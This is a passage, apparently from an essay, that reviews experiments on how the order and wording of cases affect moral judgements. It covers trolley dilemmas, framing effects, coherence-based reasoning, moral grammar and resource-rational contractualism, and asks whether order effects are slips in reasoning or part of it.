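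Wiegmann and colleagues tested the pattern on 50 people in Göttingen, using five cases in which a runaway train threatens three workers. The series had Switch at one end and Push at the other, and the three cases between them introduced the differences gradually. Half of the participants judged the cases in order from Switch to Push, and the other half judged them in reverse. They rated from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely") whether the agent should act.

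Participants gave Push an average rating of 2.16 in both orders. They gave Switch 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. About seven in ten approved of flipping the switch when they judged it first, and about seven in ten disapproved when they judged it last. Wiegmann and colleagues also asked a separate group of 100 people to judge one case each, and these people rated Switch at 4.45 and Push at 1.95 on average. The participants who began with Switch therefore gave roughly the ratings that people give when they see each case alone, while starting with Push lowered the ratings of Switch.

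In individual answers, disapproval carried over from case to case much more often than approval did. Of the 25 people who began with Push, 20 rejected pushing, and only three of those 20 had changed to approval by the time they reached Switch. Of the 25 who began with Switch, 17 approved of flipping the switch, but 11 of those 17 had changed to disapproval by the time they reached Push.

One explanation Wiegmann and colleagues consider is that people feel a need to justify prohibitions but not permissions. Someone who condemns pushing may think "you must not kill an innocent person", a principle that also prohibits the action in every later case in the series. Someone who approves of flipping the switch may not look for a principle, and so has none to apply to later cases. Another possibility is that pushing arouses a strong emotion that influences later judgements and is hard to change.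 The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

This differs from the example of Anna and Ben, where the first argument wins. In the Göttingen experiment, people tended either to condemn the whole series or to accept some cases and condemn Push. Their verdict on Push was the same in either order, so a system unaffected by order could easily match it, while their verdict on Switch depended on the order. But the experiment was small, and Wiegmann and colleagues had designed the series to produce a large effect. In the much larger 2015 study, order changed ratings of Push a little and ratings of Switch by one point on a seven-point scale.

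### How many people would have answered differently?

Most experiments on order compare two groups of people, but Dai's worry is about how order would affect one person. Joanna Demaree-Cotton tried to connect the two in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014). She argued that reliability depends on the probability that a person's judgement would have been different if the presentation alone had changed, so the mere existence of an effect does not make moral judgements unreliable.

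Demaree-Cotton illustrates the method with a 1996 experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron. In the experiment's scenario, Nick is selling a Mazda that he knows may well have a manufacturing defect, and he lies when the buyer, Kathy, asks which year's cars have it. Participants judged the lie three times, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Lying to a friend was judged worse than lying to a stranger by 88% of participants when the stranger came first, and by 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton takes the difference, 22 percentage points, as the chance that order determined a given participant's judgement, which implies that 78% would have given the same answer in either order. Her method gives similar results for the 2015 trolley study, where the differences were 21 points for Push and Switch and 24 points for Drop and Switch.

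So order does not change most verdicts. This is an important reply to anyone who takes the experiments to show that moral judgement is easily changed. But McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a difference between groups does not tell us how many individuals would change their judgement. A group difference also hides how much people vary, since some may be very easily influenced and others not at all.

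The 22-point difference in the Mazda case is a net figure, so if people moved in both directions, some of the changes would cancel out. The share of people who would have changed their answer with the order could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 46%. It would be 22% if they all moved in the same direction. The upper limit depends on the 12% who did not think that lying to a friend was worse when the stranger came first. If all of them would have thought so in the other order, another 34% must have moved the opposite way to leave a difference of 22 points, which makes 46% in total. For Push and Switch in the 2015 study, the range is from 21% to 69%.

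Demaree-Cotton's figures are at the bottom of these ranges because she assumes that nobody moves against the general trend. The bottom is probably closer to the truth than the top, since nobody has suggested why seeing Push first would make many people view flipping the switch more favourably. But her 78% is the highest figure consistent with the data, not a neutral estimate.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups cannot by itself give an accurate estimate of framing effects, so they showed the same people both versions for four kinds of effect. They concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. Like Wiegmann and colleagues, they did not extend this conclusion to all moral judgements.

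Testing the same people twice brings a new problem, because they may change their answers even if the experimenter changes nothing. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked participants to judge the same acts three times, with six to eight days between sessions, in a series of dilemmas where someone must sacrifice one person to save others. Some participants judged the same act differently in different sessions. Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How stable are moral judgments*, a blog summary of the study, explains that judgements about these dilemmas were no less stable than those collected with other moral questionnaires, so the difficulty of the dilemmas may not explain the instability.

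Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, had found much the same when he compared dilemmas with two questionnaires about everyday moral concerns. He also found that when people's judgements changed, the changes were hard to explain as reconsideration in the light of reasons. This somewhat supports Dai's suspicion that moral views wander. However, opinions can also vary from week to week around a settled view. In that case, someone's third answer should on average be no further from her first than her second was, whereas in a random walk the distance tends to grow. Only a random walk threatens the idea that she is approximating something, and showing that people sometimes change their answers does not tell us which pattern they follow.

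Counting flipped verdicts also misses changes in how strongly people hold them. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that even if people mostly keep the same intuitions, a change in how strongly they hold them is itself a problem for moral philosophy. This is a problem for anyone seeking reflective equilibrium, who will usually settle a conflict between a principle and a judgement about a case by giving up whichever she is less sure of. If the order of the cases changed how sure she was, it may determine which one she gives up, even though no verdict flipped at the time.

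Small chances of a flip also add up. Suppose a moral argument relies on four judgements about cases, and order has a 20% chance of determining each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that order determined at least one judgement is 59%. They may not be independent, since some people seem to be much more suggestible than others. In that case, the errors would be concentrated in fewer arguments.

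### Wording and smells

Psychologists have studied wording much more than order. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When Tversky and Kahneman described the outcomes in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred the certain option, but only 22% did when they described the same outcomes in terms of deaths.

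Schwitzgebel and Cushman included similar problems in their 2015 study. On the first problem they saw, 68% of philosophers chose the certain option when the wording was about people saved and 21% when it was about people dying, compared with 57% and 17% of non-philosophers. Everyone then saw a second disaster with the opposite wording. Order mattered here too, as the first wording shifted their second answers towards those it would have produced.

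The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may be responding sensibly to the wording. If "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will die, then the certain option is better under the first description. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the words mean the same thing in the second problem as in the first, so Mandel's explanation predicts an equally large effect there. They add that experts on this experiment presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact, yet showed the effect as much as other participants did.

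McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments on positive and negative wording in moral judgement, from 109 articles with 49,564 participants. In experiments that compared separate groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. McDonald and colleagues reduced this estimate to 0.22 after allowing for the fact that experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means that a random person who saw the favourable wording would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the unfavourable wording about 64% of the time. With an effect of 0.22, this falls to 56%, compared with 50% if wording had no effect.

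This analysis covers wording, not order, so the figure of 0.22 can't be applied to the trolley studies. But the same preference for positive results may have inflated the published effects of order, which is a reason to rely more on the large 2015 study than on the earlier small experiments.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann report a preregistered test of five presentation effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. One case was a version of Switch with a shark. Carl can save five swimmers by making loud noises that lure the shark towards him, but it will kill a fisherman on the way. The question described Carl's act either as saving the five or as killing the fisherman. This wording had a significant effect on laypeople but not on philosophers, whereas a problem like Tversky and Kahneman's affected both groups. Across all five cases, presentation affected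 philosophers somewhat less, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Schwitzgebel asked about correcting for the number of tests, Wiegmann said that the shark result would not be significant after the correction, though he would still bet on a successful replication. Philosophers therefore have an advantage in some cases at most, and Horvath and Wiegmann do not think that anyone could predict which cases without experiments.

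People can reverse their ranking of two acts in a dilemma when an experimenter asks for the judgement in a different way. Landy, Lemli and colleagues found this in six studies with 719 participants, reported in *Moral preference reversals*. Shoppers' preferences between products sometimes reverse in a similar way. An ideal system meant to fit such a person would have to adopt the ranking produced by one method of asking or the other.

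The evidence is weaker for the claim, made by a reader of Pigliucci's essay, that mood or the smell of a room shifts moral judgements. McDonald and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, which found that incidental disgust, the kind a bad smell can cause, affects moral judgement less than many psychologists had claimed. Disgust is only one mood, but it had produced the most striking results, and on present evidence the effects of order and wording are better reasons than the effects of smells to doubt that moral judgement is stable.

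### Learning from the first case

Someone who judges Switch after Push has thought about one more case than someone who judges Switch first. Thinking about Push may have led her to notice that flipping the switch also kills a person who was in no danger, and to reasonably conclude that flipping it is worse than it looks. If so, her lower rating is a response to a good reason rather than a bias.

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that critics of moral intuition have confused two things. There is plenty of evidence that people's judgements often change as they go through a series of cases, but this needn't be irrational. It would be more troubling if people who had all seen the same cases still disagreed merely because they saw them in different orders. Horne and Livengood think the evidence for this is weak. They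 add that if such differences were enough to discredit a way of forming beliefs, they would also discredit perception, memory, testimony and careful deliberation, which are all sensitive to order in the same way.

Their distinction matches the definition of order-insensitivity, which compares final verdicts on the same set of inputs. People who rate Switch first have considered only Switch, while people who rate it second have also considered Push, so even a perfect Bayesian could rate Switch differently in the two cases. In the Göttingen experiment, the software also prevented participants from changing earlier ratings. Someone who approved of flipping the switch and then rejected pushing might have wanted to lower her first rating. If everyone had revised their views this way, the two groups might have ended up agreeing, but the experiment could not have recorded it.

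Learning is a less plausible explanation of why order affects philosophers. In 2015, 77% of them said they already knew both the trolley problem and the moral principle most often used to explain it, and an ethicist who has taught these cases for years is unlikely to learn much from reading Push again. Push could still remind her of something, but a reminder should help only those who would otherwise have forgotten, and order affected philosophers who claimed expertise or a stable opinion no less than it affected the rest.

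A question that people answer only after seeing every case avoids the problem altogether. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked one in both of their studies. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. It would explain why pushing the hiker is worse than flipping the switch, since the hiker's body stops the boxcar, whereas the person on the sidetrack just happens to be there. In the 2012 study, 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first later endorsed the doctrine, but only 46% of those who had seen Push first did. They had all read the same cases by then, so this was the kind of difference for which Horne and Livengood thought the evidence was weak. It was also disturbing, because philosophers seemed to be adopting a general principle to fit verdicts that the order of the cases had produced.

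The result did not recur in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first. Among non-philosophers, 51% endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 58% after seeing Push or Drop first, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one Schwitzgebel and Cushman had predicted. They had seen the same result in 2012 and could not explain it.

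The new study changed the original design by putting the disaster problems between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, and by telling half of the respondents to reflect. Only 66 of the philosophers who saw Push had no instructions to reflect and did not already know of research on how philosophers respond to trolley problems. The effect in this group could plausibly have been anything from 26 points in one direction to 23 in the other, which neither confirms nor rules out the original effect of 16 points. Still, the 2012 finding was the clearest example in these studies of order changing what people think after they have seen all the cases, and a larger study failed to find it again. The effect of order on ratings of Switch is well established, but it is not quite the effect that Dai described.

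Horne and Livengood's comparison with perception does not resolve Dai's doubt about whether moral arguments would eventually lead us to a single endpoint. They are answering people who conclude that we should stop trusting moral intuitions, and they reasonably reply that order effects don't make us stop trusting our eyes. We can also settle a dispute about length with a tape measure, whereas moral judgement seems to lack an outside check of that kind, as one of Yudkowsky's readers objected.

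### From cases to arguments

Nearly everything psychologists know about order in moral judgement concerns the order of *cases*, whereas Dai's claim is about the order of *arguments*. A case describes a situation and asks for a verdict. An argument, such as Anna's argument for multiplying, gives a reason for accepting or abandoning a verdict. Order might affect how people respond to one and not the other. Someone unsure about an unfamiliar case might be influenced by the last case she saw, yet weigh two explicit arguments in the same way whichever comes first. Or she might judge each case by a firm gut reaction, yet be easily swayed by whichever argument she hears first.

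The closest evidence comes from experiments that change the order of information within a single case. For example, one version of a story might describe an act's bad consequences before its good ones, and another might reverse the order. Wiegmann and colleagues cite several such experiments, on legal decisions and on moral reasoning in children, and distinguish them from their own. Some showed a *primacy effect*, in which the information that came first had more influence, and others showed a *recency effect*, in which the information that came last did. Of the reasoners described earlier, the one who moves halfway towards each new argument shows recency, and the one who keeps whatever she accepted first shows primacy.

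These studies only weakly support Dai's doubt. Learning that an act harmed somebody is different from hearing an argument about whether the harm matters, and the legal studies concern how people weigh evidence as well as what they think is right. Averages can also hide order effects. If half of a group shows a strong primacy effect and the other half an equally strong recency effect, the group's average will show no order effect, even though every person's judgement depends on the order.

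The Göttingen series may be relevant to a common kind of moral argument, which takes someone from a case she is sure about to one she is not, through steps that each seem too small to matter. For example, if you must not push a man off a bridge to stop a train, surely you must not drop him through a trapdoor, and so on until you reach the switch. Participants who started with Push went through something like this argument without anybody stating it, and most accepted its conclusion. The reverse argument, from the switch to pushing, persuaded few people. The difference in persuasiveness therefore reflects the arguments themselves as well as their order. The experiment does not show what someone would think after hearing both.

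The 2015 reflection instructions don't fill the gap either. Respondents had to think of arguments on both sides, and the drop in the number who rated the cases alike suggests that doing so influenced them. But they came up with the arguments themselves, in whatever order occurred to them, so nobody could compare one order with another.

In one study, discussed in Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance*, the framing of a scenario did not affect people's intuitions about which of its features were morally relevant. This hints that people may be steadier about reasons than about verdicts. Many moral arguments depend on which features are relevant, for instance whether it matters that the person pushing the hiker has to touch him. If people's views about relevance are this stable, such arguments might have much the same effect in any order. However, two people can agree that physical contact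 and the number of deaths are both relevant but disagree about which counts for more, and order seems likely to change the weight people give each feature.

Outside ethics, researchers directly test whether the order of evidence affects people's conclusions. According to Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, work on how people revise their beliefs over time has focused mainly on this question. Sarnoff's own experiment adds a test of whether people's latest probability sums up everything they have learned so far, as a Bayesian's should. In such experiments, researchers can calculate the answer a person ought to reach, and so measure how far each order takes her from it. They can't do this calculation for moral arguments, but they can still compare the judgements people reach under different orders.

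None of the trolley experiments directly tested whether the order of arguments changes moral judgements. A direct test would give two groups the same opposing arguments, word for word, in opposite orders, and ask for a verdict only after both. Researchers would need to question people again some days later, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants changed their answers without hearing any arguments. A third group could hear the arguments twice in the same order, to show how much change to expect from repetition alone.

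Even that test would leave out much of how people form moral views over years. An experimenter can make sure that everyone hears both sides. Outside the laboratory, someone persuaded by the first argument may go on to read books by people who agree with it, join a group that acts on it, and never hear the best reply. Order would then affect which arguments she hears as well as how she weighs them, so her views would differ from another person's partly because they had heard different arguments. But people outside the laboratory can also return to an old argument, hear a friend put it better, and change their minds back, which a ten-minute experiment gives them no chance to do.

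## Are order effects slips, or part of how people reason about morality?

If a careful experiment found that people reach different moral verdicts when they hear the same arguments in a different order, there would be two possible explanations. People might have a method of weighing moral arguments in which order doesn't matter, but apply it badly. Or order might be part of the method itself, so that it would sway even someone who was rested, attentive and in no hurry. Only the first explanation would make the effect a slip, like forgetting to carry a digit when adding.

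Linguists often have to make this kind of distinction. In 1965, Noam Chomsky separated a speaker's *competence*, the rules of a language that the speaker has mastered, from their *performance*, which is what they say and accept under limits of memory and attention. Most English speakers at first reject the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped." But it is formed by applying twice a rule that they use all the time, as in "The mouse the cat caught escaped." Given a minute and a pencil, a reader can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped. Linguists therefore count the sentence as grammatical and blame the rejection on memory. They attribute "I didn't see nobody" to a different grammatical rule, because in many dialects of English it is the ordinary way to say that one saw no one, and speakers of those dialects don't take it back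 when they have time to think.

### A grammar of morals

Rawls compared moral theory with grammar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Native speakers can tell which sentences are grammatical without being able to state the principles they use, and Rawls thought that people's sense of justice might work similarly. He proposed to work out its principles from *considered judgements*, which people make when nothing is likely to distort their moral capacities. This excludes judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. It is an attempt to separate competence from performance, but it doesn't remove order effects, which also occur in philosophers who judge trolley cases calmly and have nothing to gain from the answer.

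Rawls also saw a limit to the comparison with grammar. People who discover the principle behind their moral judgements may dislike it and change the judgements, whereas English speakers who learn the rule behind their plurals seldom decide to form them differently.

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, developed Rawls's comparison into a theory with explicit rules. According to *The psychology of moral reasoning* (Bucciarelli, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2008), he and other theorists have formulated only a few candidate rules. One of Mikhail's rules prohibits intentional battery. The other is a version of the doctrine of double effect, which permits an otherwise prohibited act under four conditions: the agent does not directly intend the prohibited act, the agent directly intends the good effects but not the bad ones, the good effects outweigh the bad, and no morally preferable alternative is available.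 Flipping the switch meets all four conditions, but pushing the hiker fails the first because the agent intends the battery.

The theory predicts that people judge such cases quickly and confidently, often without being able to say why. In one study that Mikhail cites, 90% of participants judged it permissible to throw the switch and 10% judged it permissible to shove the man. But the two cases also differ in other ways, such as whether the agent touches the victim or harms him directly.

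In 2007, Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues reported a closer comparison, based on several thousand visitors to a website. In both of their cases, the sidetrack loops back towards the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only if something on the loop stops it. Diverting it was acceptable to 56% of participants when a man's body would stop it, and to 72% when a heavy object behind him would. The distinction between means and side effects therefore seems to matter even when the agent does the same thing. But this 16-point gap is far smaller than the gap of more than 70 points between the switch and the push in the same study, so most of the larger gap must have some other source.

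The order of cases makes no difference in a grammar of this kind. A sentence doesn't become ungrammatical because of the sentence before it, and none of the four conditions depends on which case someone judged last. If Mikhail is right about people's moral competence, the effects of order on their verdicts must be errors of performance. The tests of his rules cannot establish that these effects are errors, because they measure what most people say about each case, and a rule could describe the average answer well even if order were part of how each person reached it.

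### Cohen's argument

In 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments could never show human reasoning to be faulty at the level of competence, although psychologists had been reporting that ordinary people commit fallacies about logic and probability. In his view, a theory of how people ought to reason has to systematize ordinary intuitions about which particular inferences are sound. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence starts from the same intuitions and systematizes them in the same way, by setting aside lapses, so the two theories must agree. He therefore attributed answers marked wrong to slips, gaps in education, or the experimenter's use of the wrong norm.

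The main reply is that the two theories can systematize the intuitions differently. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had pointed out in 1980 that people may accept bad rules even on reflection. Some gamblers, for example, firmly believe that a run of tails makes heads more likely. A psychologist describing how those gamblers reason has to include this belief, but a theorist of good reasoning can reject it because it conflicts with probability theory. In a 1996 book, Edward Stein developed the point by distinguishing two kinds of reflective equilibrium. A *narrow* one fits principles to intuitions about cases, and a *wide* one also takes account of scientific and philosophical theories. If norms come from the wide kind, a way of reasoning can be part of people's competence and still violate them.

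This reply is convincing for probability, where anyone can toss a coin a thousand times and count how often heads follows four tails. It is harder to apply to morality, because the theories that would correct people's intuitions rest largely on other moral intuitions. Cohen's argument may therefore be more plausible in ethics than in the field he wrote about.

But even if Cohen's argument succeeds, it doesn't show what Yudkowsky needs, which is that people's moral competence is unaffected by the order in which they hear arguments. It guarantees that competence is free of error, but only because competence sets the standard for error. Suppose Ben's competence includes a rule that tells him to keep whichever feeling the first argument defended. By Cohen's standard, he reasons faultlessly when he ends up giving nothing, and so does Anna when she gives most of what she has.

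### Beliefs that settle together

One family of theories builds path-dependence into reasoning itself. The psychologists Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon studied how people decide difficult legal cases, and Holyoak and Derek Powell extended the approach to moral judgement in 2016. On this view, called *coherence-based reasoning*, beliefs support or oppose one another, and people adjust all of them together until they fit. A person's principles shape the verdict, and the emerging verdict also changes their view of the principles.

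In 1999, Holyoak and Simon ran experiments using an invented lawsuit, in which a company sued an investor who had posted damaging claims about it on an internet bulletin board. Before learning about the case, participants rated the points at issue, including whether such a board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. They rated the points again after reaching a verdict. Their views had shifted to support whichever verdict they chose, so that nearly every point now seemed to favour the same side.

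A network of three beliefs can show how this can make order matter. Dana knows that a friend's husband is having an affair. She is considering the principle that friends owe each other the truth (honesty), the principle that other people's marriages are none of her business (privacy), and the conclusion that she should tell her friend (telling). Each has the value +1 if she accepts it, −1 if she rejects it and 0 if she is undecided. Honesty and telling support each other with strength 2, while privacy and telling oppose each other with strength 2. An argument for either principle permanently adds 1 in its favour. Dana adds up the influences on each belief, then accepts it if the total is positive, rejects it if negative, and is undecided if zero. She updates all three beliefs at once and repeats this until nothing changes.

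| | Honesty | Telling | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the argument for honesty | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| After then hearing the argument for privacy | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| After the argument for privacy, if it comes first | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| After then hearing the argument for honesty | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If Dana hears the argument for honesty first, she accepts honesty, which leads her to accept telling and then to reject privacy. When she then hears the argument for privacy, it adds 1 in favour of privacy, but telling already contributes −2, so the total is −1 and she still rejects privacy. If she hears the argument for privacy first, she ends up rejecting honesty in the same way. In both cases she has heard both arguments and applied her rule correctly.

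If she hears both arguments before she has begun to settle on a view, she accepts both principles and reaches no verdict, because their opposing influences on whether to tell cancel out. Even a slight further reason for telling will then lead her to reject privacy, and a slight further reason against telling will lead her to reject honesty.

Whether Dana's path-dependence is a slip depends on whether one of the two settled states is better than the other. A common measure of coherence adds the strengths of the links and arguments a state respects and subtracts the strengths of those it violates. Each state respects both links and one argument but violates the other argument, so each scores 2 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 4. Neither is better, so there is no answer she ought to have reached.

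If the argument for honesty instead has a strength of 1.5, the state in which she tells her friend scores 4.5 and the other scores 3.5. She still rejects honesty if she hears the argument for privacy first, because −2 + 1.5 is negative. We could then say that she was reasoning towards the most coherent state but got stuck before reaching it. Coherence theories therefore allow for slips, provided that one state is more coherent than the rest.

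The lawsuit experiments support the claim that verdicts reshape people's views of the reasons. They don't show how often someone's moral beliefs have two settled states instead of one, which depends on the strengths of the links. If the links in Dana's network had strength 0.5, she would end up accepting both principles and having no verdict, whichever of the two arguments she heard first.

### Beliefs that conflict

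Bucciarelli and her co-authors also argue that no tidy system underlies moral judgement. In their theory, people reason about morality as they do about the rules of games or table manners, by imagining what is permissible, and their moral beliefs are "neither complete nor consistent". People can live with inconsistency partly because it is hard to detect. Fifty beliefs that may each be true or false have over a quadrillion possible combinations, too many for anyone to check. People also tend to use separate sets of beliefs in separate contexts. If an argument can bring one set to mind, the order of arguments could determine which beliefs a person reasons from, although Bucciarelli's team did not test this inference from their theory.

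One experiment tested whether people can construct moral conflicts that they can't resolve. A grammar never makes the same sentence both grammatical and ungrammatical, so the researchers reasoned that a moral grammar should not make an act both permissible and impermissible. Twenty-one people each considered six dilemmas, such as whether to push a man out of a window to rescue five children from a fire. They first judged whether the act was permissible, then altered the story until they would give the opposite answer, and then altered it again until they couldn't decide. One participant made the window dilemma irresolvable by making the man a fellow firefighter. Fourteen participants made all six dilemmas irresolvable, and all but one did so for more than half.

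This is better evidence of incompleteness than of inconsistency. Suppose someone gives saving the children a weight of 10 and not killing a stranger a weight of 8, and raises the second weight to 10 if the victim is a colleague. Her weights are consistent, but in the colleague's case they tie and give no verdict. A system that sometimes gives no answer can still be unaffected by order. Since the participants could also reverse their judgements, they may have been looking for the point between the two verdicts. Linguists also know of many sentences that speakers cannot confidently accept or reject.

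Bucciarelli and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud while deciding which of two agents deserved more praise or blame. In one story, a gun dealer sells a weapon without checks, and the buyer then shoots his wife. In 35% of the responses, participants reasoned step by step to a verdict. In 15%, they gave a verdict at once without reasons, and in the rest they gave a verdict followed immediately by a reason. Mikhail's fast, unconscious rules therefore can't explain all moral judgement.

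Most participants chose the agent who caused the outcome over the one who made it possible, but they also had a small, reliable tendency to choose whichever agent the story described second. This looks like a slip, since it would be strange to defend blaming someone more because he came later in the story.

### Approximating a bargain

A current theory in moral psychology resembles Yudkowsky's claim that moral judgement approximates an ideal. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that ordinary moral thinking approximates the agreement that rational people would reach if everyone affected could bargain. *Contractualism* is the family of moral theories that base right and wrong on agreement. A method is *resource-rational* if it sensibly balances accuracy against the effort required.

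They illustrate the ideal with the *Nash bargaining solution*, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would have without a deal. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(10 − x), which is largest when x is 5. The gains are then $5 and $10. Giving every token to the second person would produce the largest total, $20, but the first person would have no reason to agree.

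Bargaining power also affects the result. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and without a deal the first would have $4 and the second nothing. The solution maximises (x − 4)(10 − x), where x is the first person's share, so the first person gets $7.

People can rarely bring everyone together to negotiate, so Levine and her co-authors describe methods that take less effort. Someone can imagine the negotiation or reuse an earlier one, and the agreement can cover a single case or apply more generally.

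| What the agreement covers | Actual bargaining | Imagined bargaining | Reusing past agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Those affected talk it over | "Would she agree if I could ask her?" | Follow a precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | People negotiate, often through anger or remorse | "Will he feel that I value him enough?" | Apply the usual weights and choose the best total |
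| A rule for many cases | A community adopts a rule | "What if everybody did that?" | Obey the rule |

On this view, concern for overall welfare and respect for rules are both shortcuts for reaching a bargain, though psychologists usually treat them as rival systems in the mind.

The main experimental support is for *virtual bargaining*, the theory's term for imagined bargaining over a single case. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) gave participants situations too unusual to have a familiar answer. In one, a stranger offers Hank a large sum to paint his neighbour's house blue while the neighbour is unreachable. Participants thought Hank could acceptably take the money if he gave the neighbour a large enough share, as one would expect if they were imagining what the neighbour would agree to. Models based only on rules or on total welfare fitted their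 judgements less well. In other experiments, people who worked together and then divided the proceeds reached splits close to Nash's solution and considered them fair.

Nash's solution depends only on what the parties stand to gain and what they would have without a deal, so the order in which people consider the arguments doesn't affect it. If people are approximating it, order effects are departures from the ideal, but some could be reasonable. Levine and colleagues give the example of a student who arrives five minutes late twice. The professor says nothing the first time and takes away credit the second time. The student feels wronged because the first response set a precedent. If the penalty had come first, the student would have had no such complaint. Relying on precedents makes a person's judgements depend on the order of events, but it may still be worthwhile if working out the right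 response each time would take too much effort.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory in June 2026. Several deny that the bargain is a moral ideal. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two outcomes that rational bargainers would supposedly reach. Over 80% considered one immoral, and "immoral" was the most common answer for the other. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that when one party has more power, strategic self-interest cannot explain people's moral judgements without separate principles of fairness.

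Levine and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that a desperate worker's agreement to work for a tiny wage is acceptable under bargaining theory, although many people think it wrong. They suggest that equal rights might come from a bargain over general rules, made by people who may not know what position they will hold. This helps but makes the ideal less definite. The hiker in Push would never agree to being pushed. But if all six people had to choose a rule before learning who would be on the track and who would be beside it, pushing would raise each one's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. Levine and colleagues need to specify which of these bargains people are approximating.

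Other commentaries question its scope. Levine and colleagues set aside judgements about harmless but disgusting acts and the duty to care for one's own children. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, thinks they understate how much the theory leaves unexplained, since neither animals nor people who don't yet exist can bargain. He adds that the rival theories explain more than Levine and colleagues allow. Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, compare contractualism with other ideals, such as producing the best consequences, which psychologists could combine with limited resources in the same way. If rules are shortcuts, we can't infer from their existence alone which ideal they approximate. Levine and colleagues' reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), uses the commentaries to revise the theory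 and clarify its limits.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Anyone can protect a theory of competence by dismissing every conflicting result as a slip, so we need independent evidence that a result is a slip. The sentence about the mouse suggests what kind of evidence to look for. Speakers do better with it when they have time and paper, and once someone explains it, they agree that their first reaction was wrong.

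If order effects are slips, more time and attention should reduce them. Contractualism similarly predicts that people will use more accurate and laborious methods when a situation is unusual or the stakes are high. *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* tests the prediction about stakes with a case that people can judge either by imagining a negotiation or by following a standard rule. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) disputes the general picture because quick, habitual judgements persist and computational capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use. Levine and colleagues also expect people to question a standard when they would profit from a new bargain, as when a junior colleague who wants an office objects to allocating it by seniority. That extra effort may not make their judgement more accurate.

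Asking philosophers to reflect did not reduce the order effect in the 2015 trolley study, which counts against explaining the effect by haste. But a minute or two of thought about one case is a modest test, and it may have come at the wrong moment. If Dana's network is a good model, a pause after the first argument lets her beliefs settle and makes the second argument less effective, while hearing both arguments before her beliefs start to settle removes the order effect. An experimenter could give one group a pause between the arguments and another group a pause after both. The pause between the arguments should increase the order effect if people's beliefs settle as Dana's do, but neither pause should increase it if people are merely careless. If the order effect disappeared, the experimenter would also have to check that people were still reaching verdicts, since Dana reaches none when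 she hears both arguments at once.

Researchers could also show people the effect and see whether they reject it. People do not always reject patterns that theorists call errors. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against a standard axiom of rational choice that many of them had violated, and most of those who had violated it stood by their choices. Suppose someone tells Ben that he would have become a giver if he had heard the arguments in the other order. If he says that order should not matter and reconsiders, this suggests that order does not matter by his own standards. But he might say that he was lucky to hear the better argument first. Or he might agree that order should not matter but have no idea whether to give. He would then be rejecting the effect without having a correct answer to return to.

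The distribution of answers also matters. If 100 people hear arguments on both sides and then say how much of a $100 windfall they should give away, their average answer could be $55 with one order of arguments and $45 with the other. The answers might spread around a single middle value that shifts slightly with the order. Or 55 people might say they should give everything and 45 nothing in one order, with the numbers reversed in the other. The averages are the same in both cases, but we would expect the second pattern if people's beliefs settle into one of two states. Even then, order may have changed only ten people's answers, and the other 90 could have fixed views and disagree with each other.

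Clusters of answers can also come from ordinary slips. Children who forget to carry when they add 27 and 35 all get 52, but they accept the correction when a teacher points to the missing ten. Researchers would therefore need to consider both the pattern of answers and what people say when they see how order affected them. Following the same people for several weeks would also help. Someone who gives within a few dollars of $50 each time probably has one settled view and applies it a little unevenly. If she instead gives nothing for a month, hears one new argument and then gives everything for a month, her beliefs are more likely to have two settled states.

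## Does mathematical reasoning approximate a single ideal system?

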